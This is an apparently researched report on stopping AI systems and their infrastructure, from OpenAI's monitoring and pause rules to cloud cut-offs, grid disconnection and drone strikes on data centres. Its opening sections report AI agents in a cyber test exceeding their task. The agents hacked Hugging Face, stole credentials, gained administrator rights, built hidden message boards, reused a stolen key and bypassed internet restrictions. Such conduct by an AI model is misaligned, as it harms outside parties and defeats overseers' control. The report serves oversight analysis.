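OpenAI has since adopted a rule for such cases. Software monitors the models' written reasoning and actions and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If they had applied this limit to the alert of 19 July, the agents would have stopped by 12:33, more than two hours before they read the secrets. OpenAI is also building tools to halt tests across the company by type of agent or task, which suggests that staff had no single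 switch for this in July.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI, which failed the first time, ran this test retrospectively, and the investigators did not check it. The page would also have prevented the breach only if the people who received it had stopped the run.

### The warning on 27 June

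Staff had received such a warning two weeks before the intrusion and let the run continue. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

A week later the agents' traffic brought down the service. This time OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator rights, took the service offline and paused a number of tests. It fixed the flaws it knew about and let cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. Responders had seen the message board in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet grasped its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on these and other signals,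 and OpenAI concedes that some could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym for good 22 days after the June warning, and it had evidence of the problem for most of that time. Stopping the June run alone might not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it came from new runs. A longer pause and an investigation of the message board would have been more likely to protect it. In June, staff who were unsure let the run continue. The 30-minute rule is meant to prevent this kind of failure by requiring staff to stop a run when they are unsure.

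Woodward and Rogoyski also treat the incident as a failure of containment. They object to press descriptions of models "going rogue", which they think shift responsibility away from the people who turned off the safeguards and relied on inadequate isolation. Their point about responsibility is persuasive, but their claim that the models did as instructed is overstated. METR found that the instructions told agents to use only one specified flaw in each target, and that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task. Operators therefore cannot rely on instructions to keep agents within limits, and must be able to monitor and stop them.

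### What switching off could not undo

The agents had copied data before anyone stopped them. They took four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, along with credentials for its cloud accounts and internal messaging, and placed some private data in public repositories. According to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently connected with cybersecurity tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Hugging Face still had to cancel the stolen credentials itself.

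Material that agents create can also outlast them. On 19 July agents running on a different unreleased model found a stolen key that earlier agents had stored, and used it to regain administrator access at OpenAI. Another group had planted an altered software package that OpenAI's machines could have loaded automatically, though OpenAI found no sign that any did. After stopping the runs, OpenAI staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and began rebuilding the compromised systems.

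### The pauses from July to September

Most of OpenAI's stops did not halt a deployment. The stop on 19 and 20 July ended a test. OpenAI says it ran the GPT-5.6 agents in that test separately from the service it sells, and that the incident did not affect the availability of its products. The shutdown of the research model between 23 and 29 July came closer to halting a deployment, because a small number of employees had used the model for internal research. OpenAI kept the weights in restricted storage, so it could run the model again. Its report does not include an estimate of the research time lost.

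On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. In reinforcement learning a model attempts tasks, often with tools, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). The "deployment-focused" pause did not switch off any deployed model. Both measures delayed future models, which for users is closer to a freeze than a halt. Pausing this sort of training does stop agents from acting in it, however, and the improvised message boards had first appeared in training runs in May.

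The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), traced OpenAI's broader September pause to an agent in training that contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September despite restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Associated Press, the same month, instead tied the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

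This pause included inference, so it could halt systems already in use, such as agents that write code for OpenAI's own staff. It was also selective in an unusual way, since a model without tools can still answer questions but cannot run commands or contact other computers. It is unclear from OpenAI's wording whether the most capable models included any that customers were using. Press reports mostly described a pause in training.

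The cost of the August and September pauses is not publicly known. OpenAI said it would resume the work paused in September only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. In early October it was still unclear whether the work had resumed. OpenAI alone decides when that condition is met, although the July incident has prompted a bill on AI shutdowns.

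## Microsoft's withdrawal of cloud services from an Israeli intelligence unit

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services it provided to Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency. The unit had reportedly moved its data elsewhere by then. Microsoft was acting against a customer and says it never opened the customer's files, whereas OpenAI, in the July 2026 incident, was stopping its own systems and could read what they had written.

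### What the unit kept on Azure

Azure is Microsoft's cloud business, which rents out storage, computing and ready-made AI services. The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, an investigation published on 6 August 2025 with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 turned to Azure because the military's own servers could not handle the phone calls of an entire population. The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Microsoft then gave the unit a segregated area of Azure, and the system began operating in 2022.

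The system stored recordings of millions of mobile calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank, typically for about a month, though the unit could keep them longer. Previously, the unit had to select people before it could record them. The archive let an officer who became interested in somebody listen to that person's earlier calls. Sources in the unit said that officers used it to research bombing targets in Gaza and examined the calls of people nearby before a strike in a crowded area.

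According to leaked Microsoft files, the company's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in July 2025, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio. Some of this data may have belonged to other units. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of a later Guardian report, puts the archive of calls at up to 8,000 terabytes.

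Less is known about the AI involved. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) cites reports that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted material, which it could cross-check with Israeli AI systems that suggest targets. Microsoft (2025) said that armed forces typically use their own or defence companies' software for such operations, and that it had not supplied such software to Israel. If so, closing Azure accounts could deprive the targeting systems of some of their material but could not switch them off.

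Microsoft told the Guardian it had no information about the kind of data the unit stored. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data, a denial that is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's findings seven weeks later.

### What Microsoft found and what it closed

In May 2025 Microsoft said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the Israeli military was breaking Microsoft's terms of service. After the Guardian's investigation, it opened a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting. He mentioned the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He did not say that Microsoft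 had confirmed what the files contained.

Microsoft disabled some of the defence ministry's "subscriptions". In Azure, a subscription is an account under which a customer runs and pays for a group of services, and a large organisation may have many. Each request to store a file or transcribe a recording must come from an active subscription with permission to use that service. Microsoft can therefore disable one subscription, or one service, while the customer's other work continues on the same machines.

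Microsoft did not publish a list of the services it cut off. Its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, lists what the company still sells to Israel's Ministry of Defense, including software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services such as language translation. Microsoft also still helps defend Israel against cyberattacks.

This control works by account rather than by purpose, since a translation service handles an intercepted conversation the same way it handles a press release. The unit might have been able to keep working through another part of the ministry if that part still had access. According to AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025), Microsoft would not say how it would prevent a shift to the ministry's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

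Microsoft could act without reading the ministry's files because cloud companies bill by usage, and so keep records of how much data a customer stores, in which country, and how heavily it uses each AI service. These records can reveal a very large store of data in the Netherlands, but not whether it consists of phone calls. The investigators also examined internal documents and employees' messages, but Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments.

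Privacy was probably only part of the problem. The leaked files suggest that Microsoft engineers understood the data would include raw intelligence and audio, and they worked with the unit daily on its security. In May 2026 the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. The subsidiary's head was leaving. Microsoft has since promised to review national security contracts more closely before signing them, and has opened an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. These measures might reveal a prohibited use that would not show up in billing records alone.

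### Six weeks to leave

The Guardian's sources said Unit 8200 moved the archive out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the investigation's publication. Microsoft told Israeli officials of its decision late in the week before its 25 September announcement. The unit therefore had about six weeks between the first public report and the cut-off.

The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* cites military officials who said that the unit had backed up its data in advance and lost nothing. The officials had an interest in playing down the damage, but the Guardian, which had no such interest, also reported the transfer.

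At 100 gigabits per second, the unit's 8,000-terabyte archive would take about seven and a half days to move. At 10 gigabits per second it would take more than ten weeks, and the transfer would still have been running when Microsoft closed the account. If the whole archive left within days, the unit had very fast lines or carried some of the data out on disks. Part of the harm from losing the archive would also have been temporary, because the unit normally kept calls for only about a month and could refill the archive once it had storage elsewhere.

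The unit could not copy the AI services as it could copy data. Once Microsoft disabled a subscription, any software that sent recordings to Azure for transcription would have stopped receiving transcripts. The unit then needed another company's service or its own models, and programmers to adapt its software. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) reported that the unit had lost large-scale data processing and AI analysis, and that switching providers would take time. No public account says how long the gap lasted. The cut-off may have halted some of the analysis for weeks, or not at all if the unit had already switched.

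Intelligence sources named Amazon's cloud as the destination for the data. Neither Amazon nor the military has confirmed this, and accounts of the timing differ. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a reprint of a +972 Magazine investigation, places the planned transfer to Amazon after Microsoft's block. Both accounts could be true if the unit first moved the data to other storage.

Amazon would have been a safer host for the unit because of Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that it and Google signed with the Israeli government in 2021. Leaked documents from Israel's Finance Ministry indicate that the contract forbids both companies to restrict Israel's use of their products, even where that use breaches their normal terms. A company that restricted Israel's use would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israeli officials had worried that employees or shareholders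 might push a supplier to cut Israel off, and Microsoft was under pressure from both groups when it decided to withdraw services from the unit. Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted, and Amazon said it does not discuss its customers.

An article in Lawfare argues that the case shows technology companies gaining practical power to regulate state surveillance. The argument holds when a customer has no alternative provider, but Unit 8200 apparently had one that had given up its right to withdraw services as Microsoft did. Microsoft could therefore end its own participation but probably not the surveillance. Its leverage has since shrunk. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties*, citing Globes, reports that Israel's defence establishment has moved some of its cloud systems to Amazon and Google and is likely to renew its Microsoft contracts on a smaller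 scale.

To move faster, Microsoft would have had to act on less evidence. Its first review had cleared the customer, and before deciding, it gave ministry representatives a chance to show that their use was legitimate. This protects a customer that is falsely accused, but it also gives one that has broken the rules time to leave. Microsoft might have suspended the AI services in August and left the stored data alone until the review ended, but that would have interrupted a military's intelligence work largely because of a newspaper report.

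The transfer may also have put the data beyond the reach of European regulators. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland* describes a complaint in which the Irish Council for Civil Liberties accuses Microsoft of obscuring evidence of illegal processing.

### Two cut-offs linked to sanctions

Two other disputes from 2025, over an Indian oil refiner and the International Criminal Court, involved office software rather than AI. A provider can cut off an AI customer the same way, because a disabled account fails the login check for email and AI models alike. Both disputes, however, arose from sanctions rather than a breach of Microsoft's rules.

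On 18 July 2025 the European Union put Nayara Energy, an Indian company, on its sanctions list because Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns 49.13 per cent of it. Nayara has about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email, Teams and other office services. Nayara complained that it could no longer reach its data despite "fully paid-up licences", The Week reported on 28 July (*Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025).

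The court issued notice to Microsoft that Monday, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the scheduled hearing, according to WorldECR (2025). The court then closed the case in Nayara's favour and allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred. It did not have to decide whether European sanctions justified a suspension in India.

The lawsuit probably hastened the restoration but may not have been the only cause. Christakis (2025), in *When Governments Pull the Plug*, notes that Microsoft was also talking to the EU about keeping the service running, and that nobody has published an EU licence or any order to cut or restore it. He thinks the listing was enough to prompt the suspension. EU sanctions forbid companies from making "economic resources" available to anyone on the list, and the European Commission's guidance says that services can count. For a multinational with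 staff and servers in Europe, the safest response was to suspend the service, then look for a lawful way to resume it.

Nayara had no six-week warning, and it lost access to its data as well as its software. Even so, the suspension does not seem to have stopped the refinery. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut in the refinery's output to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025) quotes a statement Nayara made after the services returned, which said that its business had continued without disruption.

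Christakis describes a much worse outcome at Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch bank with a Russian parent. In 2022 American and British sanctions on the parent led other banks to block its accounts, and many of its digital suppliers said they could no longer serve it. The bank was still solvent when it went bankrupt.

On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an order imposing sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email, and JusticeInfo adds that he had to move to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Smith replied that Microsoft had never ceased or suspended its services to the court.

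These statements are consistent. Smith was speaking of the court as an institution, and Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* reports that Microsoft stayed in contact with the court when Khan's account was disconnected, to keep the court's other services running. It is still unclear who decided to disconnect him, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*, which describes Microsoft's answer to that question as vague. An opinion article in Computer Weekly claims that Khan's staff also lost their services, but the other accounts mention only Khan. The better-supported version is that only his account was closed and the rest of the court kept working.

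The International Criminal Court took the episode as a warning. Later in 2025, the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany, while Washington was reportedly considering sanctions on the whole institution. Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions* presents the change as settled, while TechRadar's *The International Criminal Court is ditching Microsoft software* says only that a replacement is likely. It is unclear whether the court has completed the move.

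### What sovereign clouds promise

The Khan affair strengthened European fears that the US government could order American companies to cut off Europe's computing services. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold more than 72 per cent of the European cloud market, according to Christakis. They and Oracle now sell "sovereign" clouds, which they promise to keep under local control.

In April 2025 Microsoft promised to "uphold Europe's digital resilience regardless of geopolitical and trade volatility". In June it added options for customers to hold their own encryption keys, for staff living in Europe to oversee technical support, and for office software to run on isolated networks. AWS announced a European cloud with its own infrastructure, run only by EU residents and able to keep working if cut off from the rest of the world. Google offers an isolated version of its cloud and another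 through European partners such as the French company Thales. Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) reported that the German software company SAP agreed in November to keep Microsoft's services running for government clients of its Delos Cloud in emergencies, including sanctions.

No US order to suspend service has tested these offers, so the right-hand column of the table is an inference from their design.

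| Feature | What it does | If Washington ordered the US company to stop service |
|---|---|---|
| Data stays in Europe | Keeps files under European law | The company could still close the account |
| Customer holds the encryption keys | Prevents the company from reading the files | The company could still close the account |
| Separate European infrastructure and staff | Keeps working without a link to the United States | Uncertain, because the American parent still owns it |
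| A European company runs the service | Puts daily control in European hands | Service could continue until it needed the US company's updates |
| Isolated network on the customer's premises | Removes the company's remote access | Service could continue, but without updates |

A contract alone offers weaker protection than an isolated network. A customer may win damages from a supplier that breaks a promise of continuous service, but the supplier must still obey lawful orders from its own government. When Israeli officials drafted the Nimbus contract, they noted that their demands about how Google and Amazon should respond to US orders for data "might collide" with American law, leaving the companies to choose between breaking the contract and breaking the law. An order to suspend service would force the same choice. In June 2026 AWS cut off every customer's access to Claude Fable 5 within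 hours of a US order addressed to Anthropic.

SAP's commitment may be worth more than a similar promise from an American company, because SAP is based in Germany and would run the service itself. SAP would still depend on Microsoft for new versions and security fixes. Christakis similarly argues that countries that try to build everything themselves would still rely on others, since even isolated systems need updates and security certificates from abroad. He would rather see democracies agree on rules for how sanctions apply to digital services, with protection for essential services and a right to due process.

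European control also does not protect a customer from the EU's own sanctions. If the EU added a customer of a European sovereign cloud to the sanctions list on which it placed Nayara, the European company running the service would have to comply.

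## Electricity and buildings: Texas grid rules and attacks on Gulf data centres

Microsoft could close one intelligence unit's accounts while still serving the rest of Israel's defence ministry. Power cuts and drone strikes on data centres are less precise, but they don't require access to anyone's account. Large sites have backup power, so a power cut can take many hours to stop one, while a drone strike can do it in minutes.

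### Batteries, generators and fuel

A large data centre usually draws its electricity from the grid through a substation, where the utility can disconnect the whole site by opening a switch called a breaker. Batteries take over within a fraction of a second. They usually last only a few minutes, but diesel generators normally start and take up the load in less than a minute. The site can then run for as long as it has fuel.

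If the generators do not start, the staff have those few minutes to shut the machines down cleanly. A chatbot service loses the answers it was working on, but its weights are safe on disk and it can restart when the power returns. A training run restarts from its last saved checkpoint.

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site. A site that draws 100 megawatts, including cooling, needs batteries that hold about 8.3 megawatt-hours to run for five minutes. A litre of diesel contains roughly 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a generator turns about 40 per cent of that into electricity, so the site would burn about 25,000 litres an hour. Twelve hours would take 300,000 litres, or ten road tankers of 30,000 litres each. After that, the site would need another tanker every 72 minutes.

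The operator can make the fuel last longer by running fewer jobs. At half load, the same tanks last about 24 hours. Cruzes rates batch analytics, which are large jobs that can wait, as the easiest AI work to postpone or move, so an operator would probably pause those first and keep the chatbots running. He also warns that the power demand of AI training rises and falls very quickly, which strains backup equipment. A site whose generators passed their tests under a steady load may therefore be less secure than those results suggest.

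Disconnecting a data centre from the grid is a slow way to stop it if it has plenty of fuel for its backup generators. Stopping it sooner requires shutting down the generators too.

### Whom Texas can disconnect

Most of Texas shares one grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). When power stations cannot meet demand, ERCOT orders local utilities to disconnect some customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. Engineers call this firm load shed. Data centres have made such shortages more likely, and Texas responded with Senate Bill 6, which took effect on 20 June 2025, according to Balch & Bingham's *Texas SB 6 Overhauls Rules for Large Energy Loads in ERCOT* (2025).

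The enacted text, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, contains two compulsory measures and a voluntary one.

| Measure | Who it covers | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnection | Customers on high-voltage transmission lines, connected after 31 December 2025 | Firm load shed | The utility cuts the customer's supply |
| Backup order | Sites above 75 megawatts with a new or expanded connection and enough backup for at least half their demand | An energy emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy | The customer runs its generators or reduces its load |
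| Paid reduction | Volunteers of at least 75 megawatts | An expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | The customer reduces its load until the emergency ends |

The law's disconnection rule has no 75-megawatt threshold, though summaries tend to apply that threshold to the whole law. Whether the rule covers a customer depends on the voltage of its supply and the date it was connected. The law firm Butler Snow interprets the rule the same way. Certain critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities are exempt. The rule also excludes every data centre that was on the grid before 2026, unless a later connection brings new load within the rule.

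In both compulsory cases, ERCOT starts the process and the local utility carries it out. Before shedding a customer's load, the utility must consult the customer "to the extent feasible" so that they can coordinate. A site with full backup power could obey either order without its users noticing, as long as its fuel lasted through the emergency. The backup order does not waive emissions limits, so an operator with a strict air permit might have to reduce its load instead.

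These powers are meant to protect the grid. They don't depend on which models a site runs or for whom, and they lapse when the shortage ends. But Senate Bill 6 also requires utilities to install any equipment needed for disconnection before a new customer connects. Texas will therefore have the equipment to disconnect each new site of this kind, and a future legislature could authorise its use for other reasons.

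### Measures that stop growth

In August 2026 Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, paused new grid connections. The pause delays data centres that are waiting for power but does not affect those already connected. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, instead lets newly connected sites start up but allows ERCOT to have them cut off in an emergency.

A bill in Congress would go further, stopping the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed laws requiring, among other things, federal approval of AI products before release. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), on 25 March 2026, and the Senate referred it to committee. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", as well as sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack.

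S. 4214 would not shut down running data centres, but its moratorium would also forbid "upgrading" them, a word the bill does not define. Since the bill's definition of a data centre includes equipment such as server racks, replacing old accelerators with newer ones could well count as upgrading. An operator could presumably replace a failed chip with an identical one until the manufacturer stopped making it. In the terms used for other supplies, the bill would freeze existing deployments, and the effects of the freeze would slowly worsen.

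It would also bar exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws, which would extend the freeze to much of the world.

### Generating power on site

An operator can reduce its dependence on the grid by building its own power station, usually fired by gas. If the site has no grid connection, ERCOT cannot cut off its power. The operator also avoids waiting for a connection, which may be the stronger reason to build during a pause like Abbott's.

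A data centre gains less independence by buying power directly from an existing station next door. Under Senate Bill 6, ERCOT must study most such arrangements with new large customers, and the state's utility commission can reject them or attach conditions. The commission may require the data centre to reduce its load during certain events, even though the electricity never crosses the public grid. If the station supplied the grid on demand before the deal, the conditions must keep that capacity available to ERCOT ahead of an emergency. The law exempts some stations that the data centre's parent company already owned at the start of 2025.

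Gas also has to arrive continuously. At 40 per cent efficiency, a 100-megawatt plant burns about 24,000 cubic metres an hour, far too much to store on site as data centres do with diesel. If the pipeline fails, the site falls back on its batteries and any diesel it has. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, gas production fell just as demand for electricity rose, partly because utilities had cut the power to some gas facilities. A storm that causes blackouts could therefore also cut off the gas to a data centre that left the grid to avoid them.

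Generating power on site also makes a data centre dependent on permits. A power station needs permission to emit pollutants, so an environmental regulator or a court may be able to stop it when the utility cannot. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines at its Colossus data centre for months without an air permit, on the grounds that they were temporary. Campaigners threatened to sue, and in July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines. The dispute did not shut Colossus down, but it made the data centre's electricity depend on a local health department, which has no role in supplying a site that only buys from the grid.

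### The drone strikes of March 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states, some of which host American bases. Within three days drones had damaged three AWS data centres.

AWS divides its cloud into regions, usually one to a country, and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres, kept separate from the other zones so that a fire or power failure in one should not affect the rest. The region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had three zones.

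IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) reproduces Amazon's notices to customers about a strike on a data centre in the UAE. At about 12:30 UTC on 1 March, "objects" hit the data centre and started a fire. The fire department shut off the power, including the generators, so any diesel on site could not keep it running. Amazon posted its first notice 21 minutes after the strike and was still waiting that evening for permission to turn the power back on.

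Amazon's main storage service, S3, is designed to keep running when a region loses one zone, and for most of a day it did. Then, early on 2 March, a second zone lost power. Storage and databases began to fail across the region, customers could not start new servers even in the undamaged zone, and the console they use to manage their systems stopped working properly. One zone in Bahrain also lost power that morning.

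Amazon at first described all this as a "localized power issue". Shortly after midnight UTC on 3 March, it confirmed in a notice that Pingoru also copied that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE, and that a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there. The company reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) and Fortune (2026) also reported three sites, but both relied on Amazon's statement.

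| Date in 2026 | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | One zone loses power after a strike and fire | |
| 2 March | A second zone fails, and storage and databases with it | One zone loses power after a nearby strike |
| 1 April | Two zones still impaired | Customers' systems down, with no way to move or restore them |
| Early May | Amazon expects several more months of repairs | Still down |
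| 15 September | Amazon gives up on data held only in one zone | Amazon gives up on data held only in the region |

W.Media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) relayed reports of renewed trouble from drone activity in Bahrain on 24 March. The region failed completely after losing a second zone around the beginning of April. In the UAE, Amazon stopped billing customers while it made repairs, according to Heise's *After drone attack*. Neither region was back to normal by late October, and Amazon had promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

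Much less is known about the effect on AI. Amazon listed SageMaker, which customers use to build and run AI models, among the affected UAE services, so some AI deployments very probably stopped. Neither Amazon nor its customers have published a list of them. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, but the military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its work. If Iran meant to hit military computing, it chose a method that could not separate it from civilian computing. The confirmed disruption was mostly to civilian services, including banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery.

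### Whether customers could move

Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says that Amazon began advising customers to move out of its Bahrain region after the first zone there was damaged, and that most did so before the region went down about four weeks later, in April. Amazon also says that most customers in the UAE rebuilt their systems in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach.

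The effect on each customer depended on what it had arranged beforehand. MongoDB, which runs databases on AWS for its own customers, used a public log, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), to tell those with copies in several regions to expect little or no effect. It warned that databases held only in the UAE region might be completely unavailable. Customers whose databases were still in the Bahrain region on 1 April could no longer copy data out or restore backups held there.

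TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* attributes the failure of standard recovery plans to the simultaneous loss of two zones. Those plans assume that a neighbouring zone will survive, and customers have to arrange remote backups themselves. But according to Amazon's notices, the two zones in the UAE failed about 17 hours apart. Between the failures, Amazon advised customers to use the region's other zones, and those who moved to the zone that failed next had to move again. This advice would have been sound after an accident, but in a war the neighbouring building may be attacked next.

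Amazon says most customers moved, but nobody outside the company has checked this. The claim is plausible because the regions kept partly working for some time and Amazon had every reason to help. The customers who did not move lost a great deal, and Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes September notices in which Amazon admitted it could not restore data stored only in Bahrain or only in one UAE zone.

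If a data centre fails, a company that uses a hosted AI model may need only to send its requests to another region, because the model's weights are the same everywhere. Its customer records are harder to replace, and the law may forbid it to move them abroad. Banks in particular may need a regulator's approval. An Oracle executive told The National (*Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026) that Gulf customers now ask about a "digital embassy", a sovereign cloud that can move to another country and stay under the first country's control. Oracle sells such services. A digital embassy would need legal agreements that most countries do not yet have.

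Companies building data centres in the Gulf have stayed and adapted to the threat of attack. Oracle is reluctant to say where its new sites are. According to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects has generally continued, and the UAE is considering spreading its planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country. This would make the whole project harder to destroy from the air but would not reduce the region's dependence on American chips, which EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) treats as a separate test.

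### Deterrence by sabotage

A year before the strikes, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace between great powers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

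The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The first state to build it might gain lasting power over every other state, or might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. Rivals have reason to fear either outcome, and so a strong motive to stop the project before it succeeds.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang then argue that a rival could sabotage a state's AI project. Frontier AI needs huge data centres, which are hard to hide, and spies can learn much else about the project. A rival could begin by covertly spoiling a training run, go on to cyberattacks on a site's power or cooling, and bomb the building as a last resort. If each side expects this, neither gains by racing ahead, and both hold back. They think the United States and China are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments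 make clear which actions would lead to which responses, and build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Critics have mostly accepted the motive but disputed the conclusions drawn from it. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question the comparison with nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation for an attack that has plainly happened. MAIM threatens to attack a project that may never work, and a strike on another great power's territory could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

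Attacks would also be hard to time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) doubts that states can judge each other's progress well enough. Satellite pictures may not reveal a better training method, and a rival could miss a real breakthrough or bomb a harmless project. Wildeford (2025) makes a related case in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* and also doubts that sabotage would reliably stop a determined state.

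Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that deterrence can tolerate some uncertainty about where the line is and what the other side is doing, as it did in the Cold War. They also ask what the critics would put in its place, since a race without a deterrent may be more dangerous. That is a fair challenge, but it does not show that the threat would work, because a leader who doubts the evidence has good reason to wait, and a rival who knows this has less reason to hold back.

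During the war in the Gulf, drones put expensive data centres out of action for more than seven months, and firefighting and power cuts added to the damage. So the claim that such buildings are easy to attack seems right, at least where air defences let a few drones through. But most customers moved their work elsewhere. A large training run would be harder to move, so an attack on it might cause a longer delay. Even then, a copy of the weights fits on a few disks, and the attacker would have to destroy or corrupt every copy to prevent a restart.

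The strikes are weak evidence of whether a great power would dare to do the same. Iran was already at war when it launched its drones, so it risked much less by hitting a data centre than China or the United States would by bombing the other in peacetime.

Iran has since tried something closer to deterrence. In late March its Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies as potential targets, and in October the speaker of its parliament warned governments and investors in the region not to give land, energy or money to AI companies that help Iran's enemies. Construction continued anyway, though an independent consultant who had rated the Middle East among the strongest data centre markets at the start of the year told EnterpriseAM that he now preferred to "wait and see". Builders have responded mainly by scattering their sites and keeping the locations quiet, which also conflicts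 with MAIM, because MAIM needs large data centres to stay visible and exposed.

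## Claude on classified Pentagon networks

In 2026, American officials and judges argued over whether a developer could stop its own model after handing it to the military. In March, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, partly because officials said the company might switch off Claude during an operation. Anthropic replied that it had no such switch, and the government later stopped relying on its claim. An appeals court still upheld the company's exclusion in September because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude before delivering it.

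### The contract and the two prohibited uses

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement.

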